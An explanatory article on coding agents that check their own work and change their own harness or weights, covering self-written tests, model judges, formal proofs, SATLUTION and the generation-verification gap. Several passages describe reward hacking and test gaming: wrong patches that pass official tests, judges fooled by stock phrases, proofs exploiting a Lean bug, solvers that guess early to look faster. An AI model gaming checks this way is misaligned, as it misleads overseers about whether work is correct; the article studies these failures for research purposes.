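# Self-verifying and self-improving coding agents: can an agent that checks its own work raise its own ability?

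## What self-checking and self-improvement mean for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. Programmers use coding agents to repair bugs, add features and write tests. Software suits these agents because they can run what they write and get the result immediately. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to use this to build agents that check their own output and then use the results to change themselves. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts 108 such methods: two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, with only part of that year's third quarter included.

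People disagree about whether an agent can raise its own ability in this way without new outside help. Part of the disagreement is over what "self-improvement" means, since people use the term for correcting an answer, changing an agent, and changing the method used to change agents.

### The agent and its tests

Suppose a user of a date-handling library files an issue, or written bug report, saying that the library reads 3/4/2025 as 4 March even when the user has chosen the British format. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. It searches for the parsing function, opens the file, changes two lines and runs the project's tests. One test fails, so the agent reads the error message, edits the file again and reruns the tests until they all pass. It then submits a patch, which is a list of the lines to change.

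A coding agent has two components, a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that produces text, and its weights are numerical parameters that only training changes. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a model with frozen weights cannot inspect a workspace, execute commands or keep track of a long task on its own. The harness is the program around the model that makes these things possible. It consists of prompts (standing instructions), tools, control flow and memory. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the core of the harness in the company's own coding agent as a loop that connects the user, the model and the tools the model invokes. A harness can be very small. The experiments in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with little more than a short prompt and tools for reading, writing and editing files and for running shell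 commands.

A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. It is one kind of verifier, which is anything that decides whether output is acceptable. In the example, people wrote the tests before the agent arrived, so the tests are an outside check, a correctness signal that the agent did not produce. If the agent had also written a new test for British dates, the expected value would have come from the same model as the patch, and both could have contained the same mistake. Running the code can show that the library returns 4 March, but not that the user wanted 3 April.

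Test results can also be used to train the model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual form of reinforcement learning for this. The model writes answers to a set of problems, and an automatic verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the reward is 1 if the program passes its unit tests. Training then adjusts the weights to maximise the average reward, which makes the model more likely to produce text that led to a pass and less likely to produce text that led to a failure. People have to write the tests but don't have to label each attempt.

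The simplest measure of the result is pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct. A more generous measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem with p = 0.02 has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of about 87%. Pass@1 is the success rate a user gets from a single run. With a large k, pass@k shows which problems the model can solve at all, assuming something can pick out the correct attempt.

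Three benchmarks recur in this literature. SWE-bench Verified consists of real, expert-validated issues from Python projects, and an agent solves one when its patch passes the repository's tests. SWE-bench Pro has the same format but longer tasks, in Python, Go and TypeScript. LiveCodeBench collects competition-style programming problems by date, and version 5 contains 279 problems from August 2024 to January 2025. Zhou and colleagues note that fixed collections like these have known problems, including leaked solutions and weak tests.

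### A corrected answer, a changed agent, a changed improver

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) observes that in much of the literature, self-improvement means that a model revises its first answer in response to feedback. The agent in the example did this when it repaired its patch after the failed test. The feedback may come from an external source, such as a tool or a test, or from the model's own critique. In either case, the agent is unchanged when it starts on the next issue. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the agent's lasting configuration from the temporary state of a task (the conversation so far, intermediate plans), which a system normally discards when the task ends.

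Now suppose that after the repair the agent adds a rule to its standing instructions to check regional settings before editing date code. The next task starts with that rule in place, so the agent itself has changed. A training run that alters the weights would also change the agent, and more deeply. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, draw the boundary according to what changes. A corrected patch counts as an improved agent only if some reusable part of the system has changed with it, regardless of whether the critique came from the model or from an external tool.

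Self-improvement also requires a mechanism to propose such rules, test them and select which to keep. Liu and colleagues call this mechanism the improver, and they reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the improver. An agent can get steadily better at its tasks while its improver stays as its designers wrote it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, uses a fixed, hand-written step to produce the instruction for each change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into one editable program. However, the rule for choosing which version to build on stayed fixed in the main experiments.

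Modifying a coding agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at repairing other people's code may well get better at editing its own. This overlap is peculiar to coding; learning to write better poetry, for example, would not help an agent modify itself.

### A definition with four criteria

Zhou and colleagues give a formal account that keeps the patch and the agent apart. They write the agent after t rounds of adaptation as

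A_t = (S_t, H_t, θ_t).

S stands for assets, which are memory, skills (stored procedures), tools and context. H stands for architecture, which means the control program, the order of the working stages and the division of labour among any cooperating agents. θ stands for the weights. Assets and architecture together make up the harness in the broad sense used above, although Zhou and colleagues use that word only for the control program.

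When the agent works on task q in environment E, the run yields three things:

(z, τ, f) = Execute(A_t, q, E).

Here z is the software artifact, in the example the patch. The trajectory τ records what the agent did and what came back, and f is the feedback, such as test results. An update mechanism U turns this experience into a proposed new agent,

Ã = U(A_t, τ, f),

and an acceptance rule decides its fate. If the rule accepts the proposal, A_{t+1} = Ã; otherwise A_{t+1} = A_t. In the example Ã is the agent with the extra rule about regional settings.

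Acceptance does not show that the new agent is better. For that Zhou and colleagues define an expected gain,

gain = E[ s(A_{t+1}, q; B) − s(A_t, q; B) ],

where s is the score on a task, the average runs over the tasks on which the update is meant to help, and B is a budget common to both agents. The common budget matters a good deal. Without it, an agent that simply took twice as many attempts would appear to have improved. The choice of tasks matters as well, because a test judges one patch, whereas a retained rule can affect hundreds of later decisions. The date bug might leave behind a rule that wastes time on every task that has nothing to do with dates. Zhou and colleagues also measure how far an update shifts the agent's choice of actions, and they treat that quantity separately, since a large change in behaviour can be useless or harmful.

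A self-evolving coding agent, on their definition, has to meet four criteria:

- Target: the change affects an identifiable part of the agent (S, H or θ), not just the task's code.
- Source: the system generates the change from coding experience and feedback.
- Reuse: the system retains the change and actually uses it in later work. Storage alone is not enough.
- Gain: comparison with the earlier agent under similar conditions shows better problem-solving, reliability or efficiency.

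These criteria exclude some well-known systems. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, fails the target criterion because only the output changes. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding better algorithms, fails it too. It may search through many candidate programs and find an excellent one, but it is improving the programs, not itself. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, both systems are solving tasks.

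Self-Harness passes, with a reservation. A model with fixed weights attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failed runs by why the verifier rejected them and what the agent did to cause the failure. The same model then proposes several small edits to its own harness. The system tests each edited harness on the "held-in" tasks that produced the failures and on "held-out" tasks whose records the model never receives. It keeps an edit only if the number of tasks passed rises on at least one set and falls on neither. For the model MiniMax M2.5, the edits kept on a benchmark of terminal tasks included an instruction to create the required output file early and a limit of 50 tool messages, after which the harness tells the agent to stop repeating a failed path.

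These are changes to the agent that come from its own runs and are used in later ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the harnesses before and after the changes, keeping the model, tools, budget and evaluator the same. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate rose from 46.0% to 52.5% for MiniMax M2.5, from 19.5% to 41.5% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and from 52.0% to 55.5% for GLM-5.

The held-out tasks are not an independent test of the gain, because results on them were also used to choose which edits to keep. Zhou and colleagues call for final tests on cases that played no part in building or selecting the update. The sample is also small, with 33 held-out tasks and two attempts at each. GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% is one extra pass in 66 attempts, while Qwen3.5's rise from 18.2% to 39.4% is 14 extra passes, which is much harder to attribute to luck. Although the agent supplied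 the edits, every verdict came from the benchmark's official tests.

### What bootstrapping would require

Bootstrapping is repeated improvement in which each version's own output supplies the feedback that leads to the next, from A_0 to A_1, A_1 to A_2, and so on. The agent must improve over the whole run, though not necessarily at every step. Outside help can enter this loop in several ways. The feedback f may come from tests that people wrote, a stronger model may act as the update mechanism U, the acceptance rule may use a benchmark score, or the training tasks may come with reference solutions. Such help is acceptable in a practical system, but it changes what the gain is evidence for. Measuring the finished agent with human-written tests does not weaken the claim of bootstrapping, as long as the results do not feed back into the loop.

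Claims of bootstrapping also differ in strength. The weak claim is that the agent learns to use its existing ability better, and the strong claim is that it acquires new ability without an outside check. Pass@k gives a rough way to tell better use from new ability. If training raises pass@1 on a problem from 0.02 to 0.6, the old model would already have solved that problem in most sets of 100 attempts. In the terms of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), such training has reallocated probability among solutions already within the model's reach. The boundary of the model's ability has moved only if, given the same large number of attempts, it can now solve problems that it failed before.

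*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows how much benchmark scores can differ between two searches that can solve the same tasks. The experiment used toy programs and no language model. Each program has eight inputs and seven operators, each of which is AND, OR or XOR, so there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible targets. A search that tried candidates blindly needed 1,094 calls to the verifier on average. A search that remembered each counterexample and skipped the candidates it ruled out needed about 10, and never more than 35. On a benchmark that allowed 35 calls per task, the guided search would score 100% and the blind search under 2%, although both could solve every task given enough calls. When Lu allowed changes to only four of the operators, no search could reach more than 81 targets.

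For trained language models, much of the evidence so far suggests that training helps them make better use of abilities they already had. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the original models solved more as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at k = 128. The choice of k is debatable because, with an astronomically large k, even random text would contain a correct answer. Yue and colleagues therefore used only values that are practical for a laboratory, up to about a thousand.

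Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied the question using pass@1, with 20 released models of up to 32 billion parameters. Yang split each model's gain over its starting point into finishing (answering within the text limit), reliability (being right once finished) and reach. Reach is the trained model's success on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's success on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. On physics problems, with the text limit used in training, finishing contributed 1.7 percentage points on average, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem was beyond the starting model, because a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% held up on resampling or reading.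 The study covers physics and mathematics, not code, and Yang cites other research in which prolonged training did enlarge the set of solvable problems.

All these models trained with an outside check, so their results test only half of the strong claim. A closed loop would face some of the same difficulty, because reward can reinforce a success only after the model has produced one, and on the hardest problems every attempt fails. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examines training without correct answers from outside, using logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters improved on puzzles with two or three characters, but struggled to generate a training signal that would help it solve puzzles with six to eight. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results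 of training with correct answers. Other researchers have reported gains from self-generated training in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so the outcome may depend heavily on the type of task and the model family.

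## The checks an agent can run, and how good its own tests are

An agent that learns without correct answers from outside depends on the checks it can run itself. It can compile and run its code, run tests that people have already written, write its own tests, ask a model to judge the result or, in a few areas, submit a formal proof to a checking program. These checks differ mainly in how much they rely on someone who already knows what the code should do.

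### Running the code, and the oracle problem

The easiest check is to compile the program and run it on some input. This detects code that is invalid in its language or crashes on that input, but the output may still be wrong.

A crash is informative because nobody has to work out the right answer beforehand. Suppose a specification says to lock an account after more than three failed logins. If the program tries to compare the number 3 with a count that the database returned as text, Python stops with an error, and almost anyone would agree that this is a bug. If the program instead locks the account after exactly three failures, it runs without an error, and you have to know the rule to see that the result is wrong.

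In software engineering, a test oracle is the source of knowledge about what a program should do. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. A program can generate thousands of test inputs, but each one needs an expected answer. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to decide whether the program behaved correctly.

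Some techniques don't require a full answer. Metamorphic testing, which Barr and colleagues include in their survey, checks a relation between several outputs. For the login rule, one such relation is that another failed attempt must never unlock a locked account. Checking this would catch some bugs, but it would miss one that locks accounts one failure too early.

### Tests that people wrote

Passing a repository's existing tests shows that the code still does what its developers wanted on the inputs they chose. These tests are good at catching regressions, which are changes that break behaviour that used to work, but they are less good at showing that the agent has fixed the issue, because they usually passed with the bug present.

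Tests that people write err mostly by passing wrong code (false acceptance). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that researchers use for training. In one of those studies, pass@k fell by as much as 28.9% when HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, was given 80 times as many tests. Tests for larger projects have the same weakness. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write deliberately wrong patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On a sizeable minority of the tasks, a wrong patch passed the official tests.

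### The same misreading twice

Where no suitable test exists, the agent can write one. Suppose a model misreads the login rule as "three or more failures". It writes this function and these tests:

```python
def locked(failures):
    return failures >= 3

assert locked(2) == False
assert locked(3) == True
assert locked(5) == True
```

All three tests pass. The first and third would also pass with correct code, so they don't distinguish the two readings. Only the test at 3 could have exposed the mistake, but the model based the expected answer on its own misreading. Fifty more tests at other values would not have exposed it either. A person who had read the specification correctly would have expected `False` at 3, and the function would have failed that test.

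*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats this as a common-mode failure, in which code and tests fail on the same inputs because both come from one interpretation. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the first one's interpretation from its code, notes or tests. Even then, two agents running on the same model may independently make the same mistake because they share training data. An agent that has understood the specification still tends to test only the behaviour it had in mind while coding. The rest may be correct but untested, so a later change can break it unnoticed.

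The order of work matters too. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that models that wrote tests after faulty code often reproduced its faults in the tests' expected answers. These tests detected 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests the models wrote independently of the code. A tester who has just read `failures >= 3` can easily assume that the condition is correct.

In other cases the model reads the specification correctly, but the specification leaves a case open and the tester has to guess. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) traces both missed bugs and false alarms to these guesses, and reports that a short list of explicit rules, with one test for each, reduces both. The list helps to the extent that it contains information the tester lacked. An agent that writes the list from the same vague ticket may just be making the same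 guesses at an earlier step. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents struggle to write strong test suites from specifications, accordingly separates errors in a test from gaps and contradictions in the specification.

### Repairing code with self-written tests

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's tests are wrong and what happens when the model acts on them. The study used four models from 2024 and three sets of Python problems: HumanEval, 378 similarly basic problems from MBPP, and 450 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the model wrote a program and ten tests from the description. If the program failed any test, the model could revise it up to twice.

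The tests were graded against the benchmarks' reference solutions. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right. But one wrong output is enough to fail a correct program, and only 59.2% of GPT-4o's ten-test suites had none. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the figure was 44.5%. Asking GPT-4o for 20 tests instead of ten lowered its share of suites with no wrong outputs to 48.2%, because the extra tests included more difficult cases.

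These figures also suggest that the errors cluster on particular problems. If each of GPT-4o's expected outputs had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only about 34% of its suites would have been free of errors, and the actual share was much higher. Shared misreadings would cause this clustering, but so would problems whose answers are hard to calculate.

The effect on repair was mostly bad. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved, as judged by the enlarged set of tests, before repair and after two rounds of repair with each kind of feedback.

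| Model | First attempt | Benchmark's tests | Self-written tests | Execution traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

Every model improved with the benchmark's tests, so these models could repair code when the feedback was reliable, but every model got worse with its own tests. In both columns, the models saw a failed test's input, expected output and actual output. With their own tests, scores usually fell less when the models learned only that the program had failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then fell to 86.6% instead of 79.3%, presumably because it had no wrong expected output to work towards.

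The main fault was false rejection, in which a test fails correct code. GPT-4o's tests failed 43.3% of its HumanEval programs, and about three quarters of the failed programs were correct. On LiveCodeBench, where its first attempts were right only 46.0% of the time, about 38% of the failed programs were correct. Giving GPT-4o only a pass or fail verdict raised its LiveCodeBench success rate to 49.1% after two rounds, but none of the other three models finished above its starting point.

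GPT-4o's tests were no better on the competition problems, where they rejected 70% of its correct programs, against 38% on HumanEval. A program that failed its test was more likely to be wrong there, but only because more of the programs were wrong. So as a model's first attempts get better, its tests have to improve too, or a growing share of the programs they reject will be correct.

Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried feedback that contains no expected answer. They divided each program into basic blocks, short runs of statements with one way in and one way out, and recorded the variables before and after each block. They gave the model a test input and this trace, without a verdict, and it had to decide whether the program had behaved correctly.

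In one HumanEval problem, the function has to return the largest index at which an element is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o's first program was correct and returned 4 for the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, but GPT-4o's own test expected 1. After the test failed, the model reinterpreted the task as returning the first such index and rewrote the program to match. When it instead went through the execution trace block by block, it concluded that 4 was right and left the program alone.

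The interpreter's record of what the program did is accurate, so this check can go wrong only if the model misreads the record. But the evidence suggests that the main benefit of traces is that they avoid harm. After two rounds, the gains on LiveCodeBench ranged from about half a point to 1.6 points, or roughly two to seven problems out of 450, and on the enlarged HumanEval Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost 1.8 points. A trace also can't correct a misunderstanding of the task. If a model has misread the login rule, a trace in which three failures lock the account will match what it expects.

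### Agents that write tests while fixing real issues

Short problems with ten tests each are not much like an agent's usual work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 agent runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They used a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases and otherwise leaves testing to the model. In the 3,000 runs with this prompt, the six models behaved very differently from one another.

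| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it ranked near the top and solved more issues than Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly always wrote one. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of tests, because the models differ in many other ways and a strong model may need tests less.

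The other 2,000 runs changed the prompt and kept the model the same. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were instructed to write at least one new test file, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner were instructed to write none. GPT-5.2 went from writing no test file to writing at least one on 466 of the 500 tasks, and solved 359 issues, exactly as many as before. Gemini 3 Pro solved five fewer than before, Kimi K2 Thinking 13 fewer, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner nine fewer. None of these differences is statistically significant. The effect on token use was clearer, with Kimi K2 Thinking reading 49.0% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) when it did not write test files.

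The study counted only new test files, which it recognised by their names. Under every prompt, the agents could still run the repository's existing tests or try out a few lines of code on the command line, and the study counted neither. An agent that wrote no test file may therefore have tested a good deal, so the results don't show that agents can do without testing. The experiment also cannot show what existing tests are worth, and it gives no reason to stop running them.

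Even for new test files, the result does not rule out a real effect. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and some of the compared runs used different releases of the harness. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged, but it newly solved 27 issues and no longer solved 27 others, and that much variation could hide a small effect. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Both models that stopped writing test files did slightly worse, together solving 22 fewer tasks out of 1,000 attempts. That could be chance, or writing test files could have a modest benefit that the study was too small to establish.

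The files mattered so little as checks partly because they contained more print statements than assertions, in all five models that wrote enough files to analyse. An assertion compares a result with an expected value, whereas a print statement only displays the result. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 prints and five assertions per task. In much of what looks like testing, then, the agent runs the code to see what it does and judges the result afterwards, much as the models did with execution traces.

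### Tests that reject the correct patch

Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan's finding that 61.9% of a set of model-written tests were defective. Rajan was trying to repair SWE-bench Verified tasks whose official tests seemed to accept a wrong patch. A model wrote additional tests meant to reject the wrong patch, and an automatic gate ran each new test on the reference patch, the accepted fix for the issue. Of 111 tests, 40 passed on the reference patch, 65 failed, and six gave no result. The 61.9% is the 65 failures out of the 105 tests that gave a result.

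Some of the failures were clerical, such as a wrong import or an argument supplied twice. In others, the test had the function's behavior backwards. One asserted that `escape` turns HTML codes into ordinary characters, when it does the reverse.

This error rate doesn't apply to model-written tests in general, because all the tests came from 11 tasks and the model retried after failures, so a single difficulty could count several times. On one task, six tests failed because of the same import mistake. The tests were also unusually hard to write, since each had to distinguish a correct patch from a wrong one that existing tests had missed. On the much easier HumanEval problems, about 10% to 15% of expected outputs were wrong, depending on the model. The audit's stronger lesson is that finding the bad tests required a patch already known to be correct, which an agent working on a new issue does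 not have.

Passing on the reference patch is not enough either. A test that requires one developer's exact wording of an error message may pass on that patch but reject other correct ones. A useful test has to accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, so *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates tests against many patches of both kinds from different agents. Incorrect patches alone would not be enough, because a test that always fails rejects all of them. Researchers have begun to train models to write better tests, and this training also needs both correct and incorrect patches.

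### A model's judgement

An agent can also have a model, either itself or another, read the code and judge whether it is correct. The model receives the task and the code, and sometimes test results or a reference answer. It can consider requirements that no test covers, and it doesn't need a working installation of the software. Its approval shows only that it found no fault in the code.

In Rajan's repair work, a model judged whether each new test would catch the wrong patch it was aimed at. It predicted that 92 tests would. Running the tests could settle 61 of those predictions, and 31 of the 61 were correct. Of the 30 wrong predictions, 14 were for tests that failed on the reference patch, and 16 were for tests that passed on both patches. The model's reasoning about what a test would check was often sensible, but the test did not run as written or did not do what it appeared to do. A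 model's judgment is therefore a poor substitute for running the tests when they can be run.

Judges also face the oracle problem. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), models without a specification reviewed Python functions that each contained one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the code revealed about the bug. If the bug broke a convention that appeared nowhere in the code, the reviewer had no basis for spotting it. The login function is an example, because `failures >= 3` looks correct to a reviewer who hasn't read the rule.

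Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges lean towards accepting, whereas model-written tests lean towards rejecting. In one study they cite, a judge of mathematics answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Some judges are also easy to fool. In another study, Llama-3-70B approved responses consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 approved them 6.0% of the time. These weaknesses matter more when a model trains on the verdicts, because it can learn what triggers them.

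Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors overlap. One study in the survey estimated that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof offers much more certainty. The agent writes a precise statement, such as "for every number n, the function returns true exactly when n is greater than 3", and a proof that the program satisfies it. A proof checker then verifies every step. In Lean, a widely used proof system, a component called the kernel does this. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement holds for all inputs. No finite set of tests can establish that here, because n can be any number.

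A proof guarantees only that the code matches its formal specification, so someone still has to get the specification right. If the model mistakenly writes "greater than or equal to 3" in the specification, the kernel will accept a valid proof that an incorrect program satisfies it.

Such mistakes are common even in published collections. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five benchmarks of mathematics problems written in Lean, along with their variants, in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. They covered around 10,000 problems in all. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable demonstration that the statement was unprovable or empty. The 4,833 findings include warnings, and many of the variants overlap, so the total is not a count of broken problems.

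Several of the faults would be easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied exactly from a textbook can change its meaning. One problem included the assumption that a sequence had no period smaller than N, although Lean could trivially prove that it had one. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

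The software around the kernel can fail too. Until version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let one command report success even when no theorem had passed normal kernel verification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, to this bug.

### SATLUTION, where people built the verifier first

Formal checking works best where people can write one short specification that covers every task. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is one example. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can be true or false, and a solver must either find values that make the formula true or show that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as verifying hardware and analysing software, and an annual competition ranks the solvers.

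*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which agents based on Claude models repeatedly modify a complete SAT solver. The system started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one agent plans changes and another edits the code, which runs to tens of thousands of lines. The new version must then pass a verifier that people designed.

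The verifier has two stages. In the first, the solver must compile and run on 115 simple formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. In the second, it runs on a larger set of past competition problems, and the verifier checks each answer exactly. If the solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it must supply variable values that make the formula true, and a program substitutes them to check. If it reports that no values work, it must produce a proof in the standard DRAT format, and an independent program checks the proof. Versions that pass are then timed on 400 problems from the 2024 competition, using 800 processors, and the results guide the next cycle.

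This arrangement largely avoids the oracle problem. The verifier doesn't need the answer beforehand, because the solver has to supply evidence for checking its answer. The agent's misunderstandings can't affect the check, because the agent wrote neither the definition of satisfiability nor the proof checker. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. The check doesn't guarantee speed, so Yu and colleagues had to measure that by running the solver.

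After 70 cycles, the three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 problems from the 2025 competition, none of which had been used in the process. On the same hardware, the competition's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331.

As with AlphaEvolve, most of the improvement was in the program rather than the agents. The agents did revise some of their own working rules after each cycle, for example by forbidding a coding pattern that had caused a failure. But people supplied the starting solvers, the verifier, the speed test, the feedback from the second stage of verification and an initial set of rules. They also withheld the competition's official scoring formula for the first 33 cycles, so that the agents would not look for tricks that raised the score without improving the solver.

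Even with these safeguards, the process produced many bad versions. Eleven crashed on some problems, four failed the checks on their answers or proofs, and nine were significantly slower or solved fewer problems. In an early trial without the initial rules, seven of 20 cycles failed and eight made the solver significantly worse. Some changes in such trials made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable, which could have counted as an improvement on a benchmark that recorded only speed.

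## When filtering by one's own checks raises accuracy

The self-written tests in the last section did most of their harm by leading models to rewrite correct programs. A model can instead use its tests only as a filter, writing many programs for a task, discarding those that fail, and training on the rest. If the tests reject a correct program, it is left out of training but not made worse. Whether filtering raises accuracy depends on how often the tests reject correct programs and how often they pass wrong ones.

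### The generation-verification gap

People have long assumed that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this assumption as a measurable quantity. The paper divides self-improvement into three steps: a model generates several answers to each prompt, a verifier scores them, and training makes the model imitate the high-scoring answers.

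Let M(y | x) be the probability that model M gives answer y to prompt x. The verifier V, which may be the same model with a different prompt, gives that answer a score s(x, y), and a function w turns scores into weights. The reweighted model is

M_w(y | x) ∝ M(y | x) · w(s(x, y)).

If w is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, this is simply filtering. Now let Q be the average true quality of a model's answers, which is pass@1 when every answer is either right or wrong. The generation-verification gap is

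gap(M, V) = Q(M_w) − Q(M).

The gap is how much the verifier's judgement can improve results before any training. Song and colleagues measure it separately because training can raise a score for unrelated reasons. In their experiments, two models gained more from the first round of training than the gap could explain, because they had also learned the answer format the benchmark required.

A related measure, the relative gap, is the improvement on each prompt divided by the largest improvement possible. If filtering raises accuracy on a prompt from 98% to 99%, the gap is one percentage point but the relative gap is 50%.

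### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per prompt. They tested mathematics, trivia and sudoku, but not code. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model scored its own answers from 1 to 10 after writing a short justification.

| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
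|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| 72 billion | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 |

The relative gap tended to grow with pre-training compute, but the absolute gap did not. In the Qwen-1.5 family, however, the 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion one, and the Qwen models with later instruction training didn't follow the trend. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, since a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect.

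On trivia questions the gap was below one point for every model. A model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for judging an answer about it. In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more training on the same fact, so a factual gap may exist mainly for facts that a model has seen only a few times in training.

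The most surprising result came from 4-by-4 Sudoku, where only the largest models gained substantially from filtering by their own checks, even though anyone who knows the rules can check a completed grid quickly. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, filtering raised accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%. The smaller models apparently could not check the grids reliably. A coding agent has an advantage here because it can write a short program to do the checking.

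Song and colleagues then repeated the whole process on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in small and large models. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models became more reliable but solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts. This loss disappeared when they checked the 7-billion-parameter model's answers against the correct ones instead of using its own verdicts, but returned when a 72-billion-parameter model did the judging. Imperfect verification is therefore the likely cause, because it lets a model settle on wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

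*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar slowdown when Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters judged its own solutions to logic puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, 43.3% in the second and 44.1% in the third. One round with correct answers from outside gave 46.6%. The third-round gain is doubtful because 44.1% was the best result from four settings for how strictly the model judged, and the other three finished below 43.3%. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% by revising its solutions in response to its own feedback, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with correct answers.

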